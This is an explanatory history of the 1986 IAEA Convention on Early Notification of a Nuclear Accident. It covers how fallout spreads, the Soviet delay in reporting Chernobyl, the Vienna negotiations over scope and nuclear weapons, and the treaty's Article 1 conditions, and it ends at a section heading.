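# The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident

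## Why warning matters after a nuclear accident, and what states owed each other before 1986

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident obliges states to warn one another of a nuclear accident whose radioactive release may cross a border. The members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental nuclear body in Vienna, adopted it on 26 September 1986. Five months earlier, a reactor had exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and the Soviet government had kept silent until Swedish instruments detected the fallout. The drafters explained in the preamble that states can limit the radiological consequences on their own territory if they learn of an accident early. How much they can limit them depends on what escapes, the weather, and how soon the warning arrives.

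### How a release reaches another country

A typical power reactor holds its radioactive material behind three barriers. GAO's *International Response To Nuclear Power Reactor Safety Concerns* (1985), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, describes them as metal rods that seal in the fuel, a closed coolant circuit, and a containment building of steel and concrete. An accident harms the public on a large scale only if the core melts and the containment fails. The Chernobyl reactor had no containment structure. Fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, so a reactor that loses its cooling can melt hours after operators shut it down. Melting fuel releases gases and vapours, including iodine and caesium, which the wind carries away in a cloud called a plume.

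A wind of 30 kilometres an hour moves a plume about 700 kilometres in a day. The plume thins as it spreads, and some of it settles on the ground, a process called deposition. Rain greatly speeds this up by washing particles out of the air. A district where it rains while the plume is overhead can receive ten times the contamination of a dry district closer to the reactor, so distance from the plant is a poor guide to who needs protection.

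As the radioactive plume passes, usually over some hours, people breathe it in and are also irradiated from outside. Material deposited on the ground continues to irradiate people who live there. Iodine-131 loses half its activity every eight days and is nearly gone in three months, while caesium-137 takes 30 years to lose half. People are also exposed through food. Milk is the urgent concern because a cow grazes a wide patch of grass every day and passes some of the iodine into her milk, which children drink.

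Two units recur below. The becquerel measures how much radioactive material there is. One becquerel is one atom decaying per second, and an ordinary banana contains about 15 becquerels of natural potassium. The sievert measures dose, weighted for the harm the radiation is likely to do to a body. Natural background radiation gives the average person about 2.4 millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert) a year. Becquerels can't be converted to sieverts at a fixed rate, because the dose depends on the substance, how it gets into the body, and whose body it is. A litre of milk containing iodine-131 gives a one-year-old roughly eight times the dose it gives an adult.

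A radiation dose of one sievert or more in a short time makes people ill within hours or days. People a thousand kilometres from a wrecked reactor receive much smaller doses. Their governments can hope to prevent cancers that would appear years later, especially cancer of the thyroid, the gland in the neck that collects iodine, in people exposed as children.

### What a few hours' notice buys

A country with its own radiation detectors will detect the plume when it arrives. A warning from the state where the accident happened can come earlier, by up to the time the plume takes to travel. For a country 1,000 kilometres downwind, that is nearly a day and a half if the plume moves at 30 kilometres an hour. The accident state can also report what instruments abroad cannot measure directly, such as how high the release is rising and whether it is continuing.

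Sheltering, which means going indoors and closing windows and vents, depends most on early warning because it helps mainly while the plume is overhead. People who hear of the plume after it has passed have already inhaled particles from it. A brick house keeps out roughly half of the radiation from the passing cloud, and a large building keeps out much more. But outside air seeps into an ordinary house within one to a few hours, so the protection against inhaling particles wears off. Planners rarely count on keeping a population indoors for more than about two days.

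Stable iodine has a window almost as narrow. The tablets contain non-radioactive iodine, which fills the thyroid so that it takes up little radioactive iodine, but they do not protect against caesium. The World Health Organization says the best time to take one is between 24 hours before exposure begins and two hours after, and considers it still reasonable up to eight hours after. It advises against taking one more than a day after exposure begins, because late iodine can slow the thyroid's release of the radioactive iodine it already holds. The tablets must also reach the right places in time. Malone's 1987 law review article *The Chernobyl Accident* recounts that mothers in Poland fought over doses for their children in 1986.

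Farmers have slightly longer to act. They need perhaps half a day to a day to bring dairy cattle in from pasture and switch them to stored feed, and this works best if they finish before the plume arrives. Otherwise, iodine appears in the milk within a day and peaks after about three days. The authorities can still stop people drinking the milk, or have dairies turn it into cheese or powder and store that until the iodine has decayed. But decay and the growth of new grass together halve the iodine in milk about every five days, so a ban that begins a week after the fallout misses around half of the dose it could have prevented. Caesium contaminates meat and milk for months or years, so a delay of some days in the first message makes comparatively little difference.

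### What the IAEA can do about safety

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote the peaceful use of atomic energy and to check that nuclear material does not end up in weapons. Its inspectors have rights of access for these checks under agreements with the states concerned. Its powers over safety are much weaker. It writes standards, trains regulators, and sends expert teams to plants when governments ask, but it cannot order an operator to change anything or close a reactor. In 1985, when the Agency had 112 member states, IAEA and US government officials told GAO that the countries that ran the plants were responsible for their safety. The Agency had no general power to make a government report an accident.

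### The duty to warn before Chernobyl

The oldest legal basis for such a duty is a maritime case. In 1946 two British destroyers struck moored mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states, held Albania liable in 1949, although it did not find that Albania had laid the mines. The judges reasoned that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge, and that Albania therefore had to notify shipping in general and warn the approaching warships. They based this duty on general principles rather than a treaty, including the principle that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

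Malone discusses this case alongside the Trail Smelter arbitration, in which a tribunal held Canada responsible in 1941 for damage to forests in Washington State caused by sulphur dioxide from a private smelter. The tribunal limited the rule to serious injury that the complaining state could prove by clear and convincing evidence. A duty to warn of a drifting plume combines the warning required in Corfu with the airborne pollution at issue in Trail, and neither decision covers both.

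States could promise each other more by treaty. Denmark, Finland, Norway, Sweden and the IAEA did so in the *Nordic Mutual Emergency Assistance Agreement in Connection with Radiation Accidents* (1963), which came into force in June 1964. Its stated aims were to help each other after a radiation accident and to agree in advance on the terms for using any help a state requested. *Information exchange and mutual emergency assistance* (Collins, Emmerson and Phuong, 1986), an article by three IAEA staff members, reports that the General Conference called for more such agreements in 1964 and the Agency circulated model texts in 1967, but that by the autumn of 1986 the Nordic agreement was still the only one of its kind between the Agency and member states.

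Neighbouring states made more progress through bilateral agreements. Watanabe writes in *Multilateral conventions*, a survey in the IAEA's bulletin, that from 1977 European states signed a number of these agreements on speedy notification, exchange of information and mutual help. Collins and colleagues name eleven countries that concluded such agreements between 1977 and 1982, ten in Western Europe plus Czechoslovakia. The Soviet Union is not on the list. France's agreements with Switzerland (1979) and West Germany (1981) were unusually broad for a state with nuclear weapons, because they covered any event that might have radiological effects across the border and exempted only military secrets.

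### The guidelines of 1985

In 1981 the United States began pressing for a worldwide treaty on emergency assistance, rather than on warning. Some European governments doubted the need for one, and as a compromise a group of experts met in June 1982. They accepted the substance of the American proposals but recommended a reference document instead of a treaty. Another group of experts prepared that document in April 1983, as non-binding guidelines on assistance. The 1982 meeting had also asked for prior arrangements on when and how to tell a neighbouring state about an accident. A further group, with members from 19 states including the United States and the Soviet Union, took up that request in May 1984. Its work produced the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), which lawyers usually cite as INFCIRC/321.

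The experts proposed that states treat an event as reportable if it involved an actual or potential release of radioactive material that had crossed or might cross an international boundary and "could be of radiological safety significance". They did not define that phrase, which the drafters of the Convention adopted more than a year later. For practical use, they offered a more mechanical test. If authorities outside the site were alerted under a plant's emergency plan, and the planning zone around the plant extended over the border, the neighbouring state should be told "forthwith".

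They went into some detail on the machinery:

- Each state should name a contact point that answers at all hours, have more than one means of reaching its counterparts, and test the lines often.
- Neighbours should agree in advance on a language or code, and on a way to verify that a message is genuine.
- The accident state should identify the plant and give the time and nature of the accident, its likely development, the characteristics of the release, the weather data needed to forecast its path, its own monitoring results, and the protective measures it had taken or recommended.

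All of this was meant for "neighbouring States", so it would have been of limited help in April 1986 even if everyone had followed it. Planners draw emergency zones that extend kilometres or tens of kilometres from a plant. Sweden lay about a thousand kilometres from Chernobyl, so only the broad definition, with its undefined phrase, could have covered it. The experts also thought that a neighbour should not normally protect its people sooner or more strictly than the accident state protected its own. That advice makes sense if the accident state acts promptly, but if it delays, a neighbour that follows the advice will also be late to protect its people.

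The reasons nobody had made the guidelines binding are harder to document than their contents. Collins and colleagues blame complacency more than opposition: officials thought guidance was good to have, but assumed they would probably never need it and set it aside. The parallel treaty on assistance, however, met open resistance. The US State Department told GAO in May 1985 that many governments saw such a treaty as an intrusion into domestic matters such as safety regulation, and that it saw "no prospect of an imminent change". Other governments worried about liability and about the years that negotiation and ratification might take. These objections concerned assistance, but it is a fairly safe inference that they also held back a treaty on warning, since a duty to report accidents exposes a country's reactors to foreign scrutiny at least as much as a duty to accept terms for foreign help.

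Mistrust between the blocs also made it harder to share information. The United States was holding off from joining the IAEA's system for sharing reports of reactor incidents, partly because American officials doubted that the Soviet Union would contribute as much as it received. The system was a tool for learning from incidents and had no role in emergencies. In 1983 the Soviet Union agreed to take part, and that September it reported a serious accident at a meeting for sharing such reports for the first time, a 1982 fire at its Armenian nuclear plant.

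### What the Soviet Union owed in April 1986

None of these treaties obliged the Soviet Union to report a reactor accident to Sweden or Poland. It was not a party to the Nordic agreement, and its 1971 agreement with the United States on nuclear accidents concerned weapons. Soviet experts had helped write the guidelines, but these were not binding. When a reporter asked Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, in September 1986 what the new Convention would have changed that April, he replied, "There is a difference between guidelines and an obligation" (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

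That left customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. Lawyers disagreed about it within days of the accident. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say*, Edith Brown Weiss of Georgetown University relied on the Corfu Channel judgment to argue that a state must give "timely and adequate notice" of such an accident, with enough information for other countries to assess the risk and protect themselves. Malone cites a 1972 article in which Kelson had already argued that a state which permits abnormally dangerous activities must notify any other state those activities threaten.

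Phillip Trimble of the University of California, Los Angeles, took the narrower view in the same newspaper article. He said that, apart from specific treaties, countries had not been held responsible for pollution that crossed borders, and that such responsibility was not established law. He was talking about paying for damage, so his remark bears only indirectly on the duty to warn. The State Department had given GAO better evidence of doubt about that duty the year before, in a list of unsettled legal questions. One was whether the country where an accident occurs has a duty to notify any other country.

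Brown Weiss probably had the stronger argument. Nothing in the Corfu principle limits it to mines or ships, and a court can ask a state to pass on a warning without first deciding who pays for contaminated crops. But the duty she described set no deadline, and it did not oblige the Soviet Union to inform the IAEA, explain the cause or publish measurements. Like Albania's liability, it also depended on the state knowing of the danger. Boris Shcherbina, the deputy premier who led the Soviet investigation, later attributed the delay to a failure to grasp the scale of the accident and to realize that contamination would leave the country. If that was true, even the wider reading may not have required a warning in the first hours, when people need one to shelter and take iodine in time. No foreign government could force a ruling on the point, because the Soviet Union had never accepted the compulsory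 jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

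## From the Chernobyl explosion to a signed treaty, April to September 1986

Chernobyl's fourth reactor exploded at about 1:25 a.m. Moscow time on Saturday 26 April 1986, while its operators were running an electrical test during a routine shutdown. The Soviet government first publicly acknowledged the accident at about 9 p.m. on Monday. Shcherbina later said the delay occurred because officials had not grasped the scale of the accident. Historians can now check his explanation against the government's own papers, which support it for part of the weekend.

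### Saturday and Sunday in Kyiv and Moscow

The plant's director, Viktor Brukhanov, signed an accident report some time after 10 a.m. on Saturday and sent it to his Communist Party superiors in Kyiv and Moscow. He listed one person dead and one missing. Higginbotham recounts in *An Explosion Occurred in Power Unit No. 4* that Brukhanov also gave radiation levels far below the real ones.

Other reports to Moscow were just as reassuring, although the reactor core was exposed to the open air. Vitaly Vorotnikov, a member of the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, wrote in his diary that, according to Brukhanov, the fire was out and the reactor undamaged. The diary is among the Soviet documents in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019). The energy ministry reported that firefighters had finished by 3:30 a.m. and that the core was cooling, and passed on health officials'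 opinion that nobody needed to leave the city.

Poor instruments explain some of this. *Political Fallout* (2014), a study of Soviet civil defence at Chernobyl based on Ukrainian archives, notes that the plant's working meters could not show more than 1,000 microroentgens an hour. So the KGB reported the level at the site of the explosion as "up to 1000". The true level was about 10,000 times higher.

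Civil defence officers on the spot wanted to warn the population and evacuate them. Vladimir Gubarev, science editor of the Party newspaper *Pravda*, later wrote to the Central Committee that the radiation situation in Pripyat, the city built for the plant's workers, had been "clear within an hour". He also described local authorities as unable to act without orders from Moscow.

Moscow sent a commission under Shcherbina that day. At 8 p.m. the Ukrainian government secretly ordered 1,125 buses prepared for an evacuation of Pripyat. The buses began taking people away on Sunday afternoon, about 36 hours after the explosion. On Monday Nikolai Ryzhkov, the prime minister, told the Politburo that the radioactive plume had reached Vilnius, nearly 500 kilometres to the north-west, on Sunday.

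### Monday at Forsmark

Workers at Forsmark, a nuclear plant on the Swedish coast north of Stockholm, set off radiation alarms early on Monday morning, probably at seven. Greenwald's *Deadly Meltdown* (1986), a report for *Time*, gives the time as 9 a.m. So does a chronology published by Laka, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy, but its times appear to be two hours ahead of Swedish time, as Moscow's was. Seven o'clock also fits better with the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986), which records that the institute heard from Forsmark at around ten, some time after the plant had begun looking for a leak.

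The staff assumed the leak came from their own plant. They found that all three reactors were clean but the ground outside was contaminated, as if something had escaped through a chimney, so they declared an alert and sent home everyone they could spare. About 700 people queued at a sports hall in a nearby village, where staff checked some 300 of them for radioactivity. None came close to the level that required action, though some had to leave their shoes behind. The power company prepared to shut down a reactor, told two oil-fired stations to get ready and gave notice of cuts in electricity sales to Norway, but cancelled all of this the same afternoon.

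Meanwhile, reports from elsewhere made a leak at Forsmark look less and less likely. The research centre at Studsvik, 200 kilometres down the coast, had abnormal readings, and the other Swedish plants found them too as they checked. Finland and Denmark confirmed that they had also recorded abnormal readings.

The National Defence Research Institute heard about Forsmark at 12:15 and immediately analysed an air filter from its Stockholm station, which it ran to detect secret nuclear tests. Bombs and reactors release different mixtures of radioactive isotopes. Caesium-134 builds up in reactor fuel over months of operation, while a bomb produces almost none. On a filter exposed near Stockholm from that afternoon, the activity of caesium-134 was about half that of caesium-137. From several such ratios, the analysts concluded that a reactor had failed somewhere.

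Swedish experts used weather data to work out which direction the radioactivity had come from. Every morning the Swedish meteorological service sent the defence institute computed paths of the air arriving at its stations. Monday's air had reached Stockholm over Latvia or Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. That ruled out every Swedish reactor and left five Soviet sites, including Chernobyl. The radiation protection institute had this result at around 1 p.m., three hours after Forsmark's first call. In the afternoon, air force jets with filters under their wings sampled the air along the eastern border and at heights up to 12 kilometres, partly to rule out a nuclear-powered satellite falling back to Earth as the source.

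Forsmark was the first place where anyone acted on the fallout, but instruments elsewhere had already registered it. Finland is usually credited with an earlier reading, at a military station in Kajaani on Sunday evening. That is plausible, since Snihs (1996), in *Contamination and Radiation Exposure*, dates the arrival of the release in the Nordic countries to late on 27 April. Some of Sweden's 25 permanent gamma radiation stations, left over from the years of nuclear weapons tests, also showed a rise on Sunday. Nobody began to collect their data systematically until late on Monday morning, after Forsmark had raised the alarm.

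The Swedish embassy in Moscow told the Soviet authorities that a severe nuclear accident had probably happened in the south-west of the Soviet Union, but they denied it. The embassy asked again that afternoon and still got no confirmation, according to the Kyiv Post. Persson, one of the Swedes who helped trace the plume, remembered starting to fear that he had been wrong and had caused a political crisis without telling his superiors what he was doing.

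### The Politburo's decision to speak

The Politburo also met that Monday, and its working record survives in the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986). Dolgikh, the Party secretary responsible for energy, opened with a report on the explosion. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, asked what they should do with the information, and Dolgikh replied that they first had to finish containing the release. Gorbachev overruled him, saying, "We should issue a statement quickly, we must not delay." Several others agreed. Andrei Gromyko, who had been foreign minister for decades, wanted wording that would not cause excessive anxiety or panic.

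Nobody in the record mentioned Sweden or proposed warning the countries downwind or the IAEA. Gromyko came closest when he suggested giving special information to "our friends", because they bought Soviet reactors. Gorbachev answered that the Soviet public came first. Anatoly Dobrynin, the former ambassador in Washington, said the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway.

It is unclear whether the Politburo decided to announce the accident before it knew that Sweden had noticed, because the record gives no hour for the meeting. Dolgikh quoted radiation readings from nine that morning, so he was speaking after the first alarm at Forsmark, which went off at about nine Moscow time. The officials who dealt with the Swedish embassy were still denying or declining to confirm an accident that afternoon, the same day their leaders decided to announce it.

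A newsreader read an announcement of four or five sentences on the main television news at about nine that evening. The government acknowledged that an accident at Chernobyl had damaged a reactor, and said it was dealing with the consequences, helping those affected and setting up a commission. It gave no date for the accident, no radiation figures and no advice for anyone abroad.

The length of the notification delay depends on the starting point. All times below are Moscow time, and each delay is measured to 9 p.m. on 28 April.

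| Counted from | Time | Delay in hours |
|---|---|---|
| The explosion | 1:25 a.m., 26 April | about 67½ |
| The plant director's report | after 10 a.m., 26 April | up to 59 |
| Kyiv's order to assemble buses | 8 p.m., 26 April | 49 |
| The start of the evacuation | about 1:30 p.m., 27 April | about 31½ |
| The first alarm at Forsmark | about 9 a.m., 28 April | about 12 |

Even these figures flatter the Soviet government a little, because they treat a domestic news item as a warning to the states affected.

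### Secrecy or ignorance?

Ignorance seems a good explanation for the Soviet government's silence during most of Saturday. If it believed the reports it had received that morning, it thought the fire was out and the reactor was intact. An honest message to Sweden at noon would have been badly wrong. Ryzhkov told the Politburo that Saturday's information had been "more or less calm" until Shcherbina and the energy minister flew to the site and found things worse.

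The leaders still had poor figures on Monday. Dolgikh told them that the cloud had spread 60 kilometres, and Ryzhkov immediately corrected him with the news about Vilnius. Marshal Akhromeyev, chief of the general staff, said the cloud was moving south and west. Dolgikh also believed that only 5,000 of Pripyat's 45,000 residents remained, but Higginbotham cites a count of 27,500 evacuated as of the following morning. At a later session, Dolgikh reported that the reactor was "practically destroyed", and the leaders set up a special group to manage the crisis. The group first met on Tuesday.

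But officials did not need accurate figures to know that the accident was serious, and by Saturday evening those in Kyiv were sending for more than a thousand buses. A message then giving only the place, the time and the fact that a city might have to be evacuated would have given Sweden about a day's notice of the plume. By Monday the Politburo knew that the plume had crossed most of the western Soviet Union, so ignorance cannot explain the Soviet denial that afternoon.

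Officials' later actions make secrecy even more plausible. *Political Fallout* records that on 8 May the Party sent its propagandists a circular saying that the population was being "promptly and fully informed", with instructions to "destroy after reading". The same day, the health ministry raised the permitted radiation dose for the population tenfold. On 21 May a deputy health minister sent Ukrainian doctors a coded telegram telling them to record a nervous complaint, and not mention radiation, for patients who had been exposed but did not have acute radiation sickness.

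On this evidence, ignorance explains roughly the first twelve to eighteen hours of the delay, and secrecy explains most of the remaining fifty. The two also reinforced each other. Local officials waited for orders, the KGB chief told the Politburo with apparent satisfaction that only "a small circle of people" knew, and a government that discourages bad news tends to get it late. A treaty could help when a government knows about an accident and keeps quiet, but it could do much less when the government has misinformed itself.

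### The first week without data

For several days, governments abroad had to work out the risk from their own measurements. Sweden decided very early which doses would call for action, then calculated contamination limits for milk, grass and ground from them, using conversion factors that the institute considered very uncertain. Farmers had to keep cows indoors until inspectors had cleared the local grass. By 2 May, officials were sampling milk at all 42 of the country's commercial dairies. They advised people not to go within 100 kilometres of Chernobyl and saw no need for iodine tablets, though chemists reported selling more of them. The institute's switchboard took up to 2,000 calls a day, and many callers never got through.

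Poland was closer and could not wait for figures from Moscow. It had run its own system for monitoring contamination since 1964, and from 29 April it gave iodine to millions of children. Radio Liberty, an American-funded station, told Soviet listeners about the Swedish, Finnish and Norwegian readings on the first evening and gave them detailed instructions, according to RFE/RL's own history.

Soviet silence also made true statements hard to believe. The Soviet government announced that two people had died, which was correct for the first day, but American analysts wrote that "the entire intelligence community" considered this figure preposterous. A news agency meanwhile reported that the toll might pass 2,000. In September, Blix, speaking for the IAEA, put radiation deaths at about 30.

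The delay did surprisingly little to increase radiation doses in Sweden. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection judged the doses people received while the cloud was passing to be negligible. Nearly all of the expected dose came from caesium deposited on the ground, which earlier notification would not have prevented. Sweden was also lucky that cows had barely begun to graze in the south, so the restrictions came in time and iodine in dairy milk stayed far below the limit. The best documented harm there was the disruption at Forsmark, where a nuclear plant evacuated hundreds of people and prepared to stop a reactor even though nothing was wrong with the plant.

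The harm was far greater inside the Soviet Union. Gubarev blamed secrecy, lack of information and incompetence for unnecessary deaths, especially among firefighters. Five years later the Soviet deputy prosecutor general wrote that 160,000 children under seven had been living in the area most contaminated with iodine-131, and that 17 per cent of them (about 27,000) had received thyroid doses above 100 rem, or one sievert. Much of this dose probably came from milk in the following weeks, so the first three days don't explain all of it, but iodine tablets would have done the most good in those days.

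### How a treaty got onto the agenda

The leaders of the seven largest industrial democracies were about to meet in Tokyo when news of the accident broke. In a statement on 5 May, they offered sympathy and help, asked the Soviet Union for information and called for an early convention on reporting nuclear accidents. They also affirmed that nuclear power, "properly managed", would continue to produce a growing share of the world's electricity. They had their own nuclear industries to consider, and a treaty on warning would make this position easier to defend to voters.

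Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on President Reagan's National Security Council, called the Soviet handling of Chernobyl a "PR fiasco". But he advised against exploiting it too much, because that might put off Europeans and drive Gorbachev into a corner.

Gorbachev gave his first public account in a television address on 14 May, eighteen days after the explosion. He attacked Western press coverage and extended the Soviet pause in nuclear testing. He also proposed an international safety regime for nuclear power that would include prompt warning of accidents, which was much the same as what the Soviet Union's critics were asking for. The next day the Austrian chancellor, Fred Sinowatz, proposed to his parliament that states quickly conclude two conventions, one on early notification and one on assistance.

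Gorbachev also had practical reasons. At a later Politburo session, he insisted on informing both the West and the socialist countries, pointing out that the socialist countries ran reactors the Soviet Union had supplied. Soviet officials had already let Blix and two experts visit a week after the accident and see the wrecked plant from the air.

On 21 May the IAEA's Board of Governors, the smaller group of member states that directs the Agency between its annual conferences, decided to have government experts draft both agreements. On 13 June it asked for a special session of the General Conference, which includes all member states. The Agency's rules required such a session to open within 90 days, but it opened after 103, so the delegates first had to suspend the rule.

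### What the experts argued about

Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August under Ambassador van Gorkom of the Netherlands. They built on the 1985 guidelines, which already provided the basic mechanisms, and adopted both drafts by consensus. Most of the difficulty was over Article 1 of the notification treaty, which defines the accidents it covers. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) includes the rival proposals and a summary of the final afternoon's debate.

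**Nuclear weapons.** Iran proposed a treaty covering any nuclear incident, "including nuclear weapons or nuclear weapon tests". Sweden wanted a clear obligation to report serious releases from weapons accidents and tests, and its expert expected the public to ask why the draft had none. The American expert opposed this for most of the four weeks. He wanted a treaty about reactors and the plants that make and handle their fuel, which he thought posed by far the greatest risk. He argued that weapons did not endanger the public enough to need such detailed rules, and he also cited national security. Until the day before the end, he had instructions to resist even an implicit mention of weapons activities.

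The American technical argument was reasonable about power stations, since a reactor core holds far more long-lived material than a warhead. It is less convincing as a reason for leaving weapons out altogether, because if weapons accidents rarely contaminate another country, a duty to report the ones that do would rarely apply. The real objection was presumably that such a duty would force a government to disclose where its weapons were and that something had gone wrong with them.

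Italy first proposed making states report any accident with a significant release, whether or not it crossed a border. When that failed, Italy joined Austria and Switzerland in proposing a narrower text, under which a state would also have to notify if the accident had led it to take emergency measures to protect its own people. This test was attractive because anyone can see whether a government has evacuated a city. At Chernobyl, the duty would have arisen by Sunday afternoon at the latest, without anyone having to predict where the wind would go.

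Opponents replied that the Board had asked only for a treaty on accidents with possible effects across borders. The Italian expert thought this interpretation of the Board's decision was too narrow. His main objection was that the draft let the state where the accident happened judge both whether the release would cross a border and whether it would matter on the other side. He thought the duty to warn should apply until it was clear that other states would not be affected. He could not join the consensus on scope, and reserved Italy's position until September.

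He had identified the weakest point in the draft. In the first hours after an accident, the state where it happened knows least about the size of the release and has the most reason to hope that it is small. Italy's rule would have treated this uncertainty as grounds for warning other states, but under the text the others accepted, an optimistic government could use it to justify waiting.

The experts set no numerical threshold in the treaty for the size of a reportable release. They kept the undefined phrase "radiological safety significance" from the guidelines. The Swedish expert acknowledged that the terms were rather general and suggested that neighbouring states could write "well-defined trigger levels" into their own agreements.

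A numerical threshold would have been difficult to apply. Brukhanov's staff could not measure what was escaping, and where it came down depended on rain. Ground contamination in Sweden ranged from almost nothing in the far north to more than 85,000 becquerels of caesium-137 per square metre around Gävle. But agreement on a threshold might have been possible. The Swedish institute observed that the levels at which various countries had acted that spring agreed reasonably well, although officials had set them hastily and largely by rule of thumb. Omitting the threshold was simpler, and it also let the accident state decide what counted as significant.

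### The compromise of 15 August

The experts were still deadlocked over scope on the evening of 14 August. The next morning several of them, including the Iranian expert, asked van Gorkom to try again. He and the chairman of the working group on scope consulted the most active delegations and the nuclear-weapon states, and that afternoon they presented a new one-sentence article. Under it, states "may notify" in the event of nuclear accidents other than those in Article 1, with the aim of minimizing radiological consequences.

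The idea closely resembled part of a Spanish proposal from the day before, under which the treaty would also have applied to any other accident that a state chose to report. The article added nothing legally, since governments had always been free to volunteer information, but it was politically useful. It let the United States accept a treaty that referred to other accidents without naming weapons, and it gave a concession to the countries that had wanted weapons covered.

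They also got promises. The experts from four nuclear-weapon states put their governments' intentions on record, in noticeably different terms:

- The United States would voluntarily notify *all* accidents that had, or might have, effects across borders.
- The Soviet Union saw the new article as establishing the conditions for it to notify accidents with nuclear weapons, or nuclear explosions, whose consequences for other states were radiologically significant.
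- The United Kingdom intended to notify accidents with nuclear weapons, and would say so more formally in September.
- China was prepared to notify nuclear accidents caused by nuclear weapons.

France later made a similar declaration, so all five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as having nuclear weapons had now made one. None of these declarations binds a government as the Convention's own duties do, and a later government could drop them without breaking the Convention. They are also vaguer about tests than about accidents. Of the four made that August, only the Soviet one expressly mentioned nuclear explosions. A planned test that leaks is not obviously an accident, so a government could stay silent about it without breaking the literal terms of a promise about accidents.

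Sweden accepted the result "only with the greatest reluctance", but its expert stressed that states joining the Convention would take on binding obligations of a kind no earlier multilateral treaty had contained.

### What the Soviet Union told the IAEA

While the experts in Vienna were drafting rules to require openness about nuclear accidents, the Soviet government was deciding how much to disclose about Chernobyl. On 3 July, Shcherbina told the Politburo that reactors of this type were "potentially dangerous" and that staff mistakes were only part of the cause, according to the minutes cited in *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020). The next day, the KGB circulated a list of 26 topics connected with the accident and the degree of secrecy each required, starting with information that revealed the true reasons for the accident.

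In late August Soviet specialists gave more than 500 foreign colleagues a long report on the accident at a meeting in Vienna. Blix called it "comprehensive and very frank", and it contained far more than anyone had expected in April. But a later study of the declassified papers, reported by the Los Angeles Times (1992), accused the leadership of keeping one version of the truth for the East, another for the West and a third for the IAEA. The draft Convention required a state that had an accident to report the cause, "assumed or established". The Soviet case suggests that a government can describe an accident at length and still withhold what reflects worst on its own designs.

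### The special session, 24 to 26 September

The Board took note of both drafts on 22 September and passed them to the General Conference, which opened in Vienna's Hofburg palace two days later. Ministers had come to adopt texts their experts had already settled, so much of the debate was about nuclear power itself. Peter Jankowitsch, the Austrian foreign minister, called the two conventions a first step. According to the IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987), he also asked for binding safety standards that the Agency could verify and for an agreement on compensating other countries for damage. He hoped the whole world would eventually give up nuclear energy. Blix thought the world could not do without it for now and defended its record at length, but he agreed that nuclear safety had too few binding rules compared with shipping and aviation.

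Some delegations, including Indonesia's, still wanted a broader treaty on warning. Indonesia took note of assurances by certain countries that they would give notice of all nuclear accidents, but the conference did not reopen Article 1. It adopted both conventions on 26 September, and governments began signing the same day.

The companion treaty, the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency, allows a state that needs help to ask any other party for it, directly or through the IAEA, wherever the accident began. Each party asked decides whether it can help, and on what terms. The requesting state directs the work on its own territory unless the two agree otherwise. Parties also tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could lend. Sixteen months earlier, the US State Department had seen no early prospect of this treaty. It entered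 into force on 26 February 1987.

The notification treaty took effect sooner because of its final clauses. Many treaties need dozens of ratifications, which can take parliaments years. Article 12 of the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) required the consent of only three states, and a government could consent by signature alone if its own law allowed. Three did so on 26 September, and the Convention entered into force on 27 October, six months and a day after the explosion. States could also declare that they would apply it provisionally before it bound them. Jankowitsch had promised that Austria would comply from the start.

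Blix told the conference that the drafting showed "no inherent need for the work of international organizations to be slow". It went quickly partly because the experts took much of the text from earlier work. Countries with reactors wanted to reassure their voters and countries without them wanted to be warned, so both had an interest in an agreement, as Cameron (1988) stressed in an early legal commentary. The Soviet Union had reason to support a notification rule because its own accident had just shown the need for one. The negotiators also saved time by leaving out, or making voluntary, most of what they could not agree on: weapons, numerical limits and accidents whose effects might not cross a border.

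The low threshold for entry into force also meant that when the convention took effect on 27 October, its duty to warn bound only the handful of states that had already given their full consent. Some 60 states had signed by the time Blix reported to the United Nations General Assembly that autumn, but most had done so subject to ratification. The Soviet Union was among the signatories and ratified soon afterwards.

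## What the treaty requires, and above what threshold

The Convention's duty to warn applies only when an accident meets every condition in Article 1. There are four:

1. The accident involves a facility or activity on a list in the same article, and the state, or a person or company under its jurisdiction or control, runs it.
2. The accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to.
3. The material has crossed an international border, or may cross one.
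4. The release "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

The treaty covers reactors, plants that make or reprocess nuclear fuel, sites that manage radioactive waste, and the transport and storage of fuel and waste. It also covers radioisotopes, the radioactive substances that people use in farming, industry, medicine and research, from manufacture to disposal, and the use of radioisotopes to power spacecraft.

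The words "may" and "could" require only a possibility that a release will cross a border and be significant. The duty to notify therefore arises before a government is sure where the plume will go or has calculated the dose on the other side. The threshold for the release itself is higher, because it must be happening or *likely*. Berthold Moser, in a 1989 commentary reprinted in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), takes "likely" to mean probable. The equally authentic French text supports this reading, since it uses "entraînera probablement" (will probably cause).

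The Convention is narrower than the IAEA's 1985 guidelines, which covered any "actual or potential" release, because it applies only when a release has occurred or is likely. If engineers put the chance that a damaged reactor will release its contents at one in five, neighbouring states would badly want to know, but the state where the accident happened could argue that a release is not yet likely and that it need not notify them.

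None of the four conditions contains a number, and the treaty doesn't specify a dose, a quantity of radioactivity or a distance anywhere else. It also doesn't define "accident" or "radiological safety significance". Somebody has to apply these terms within hours, when usually only the state where the accident happened has the information to do so.

### The first alarm and the details

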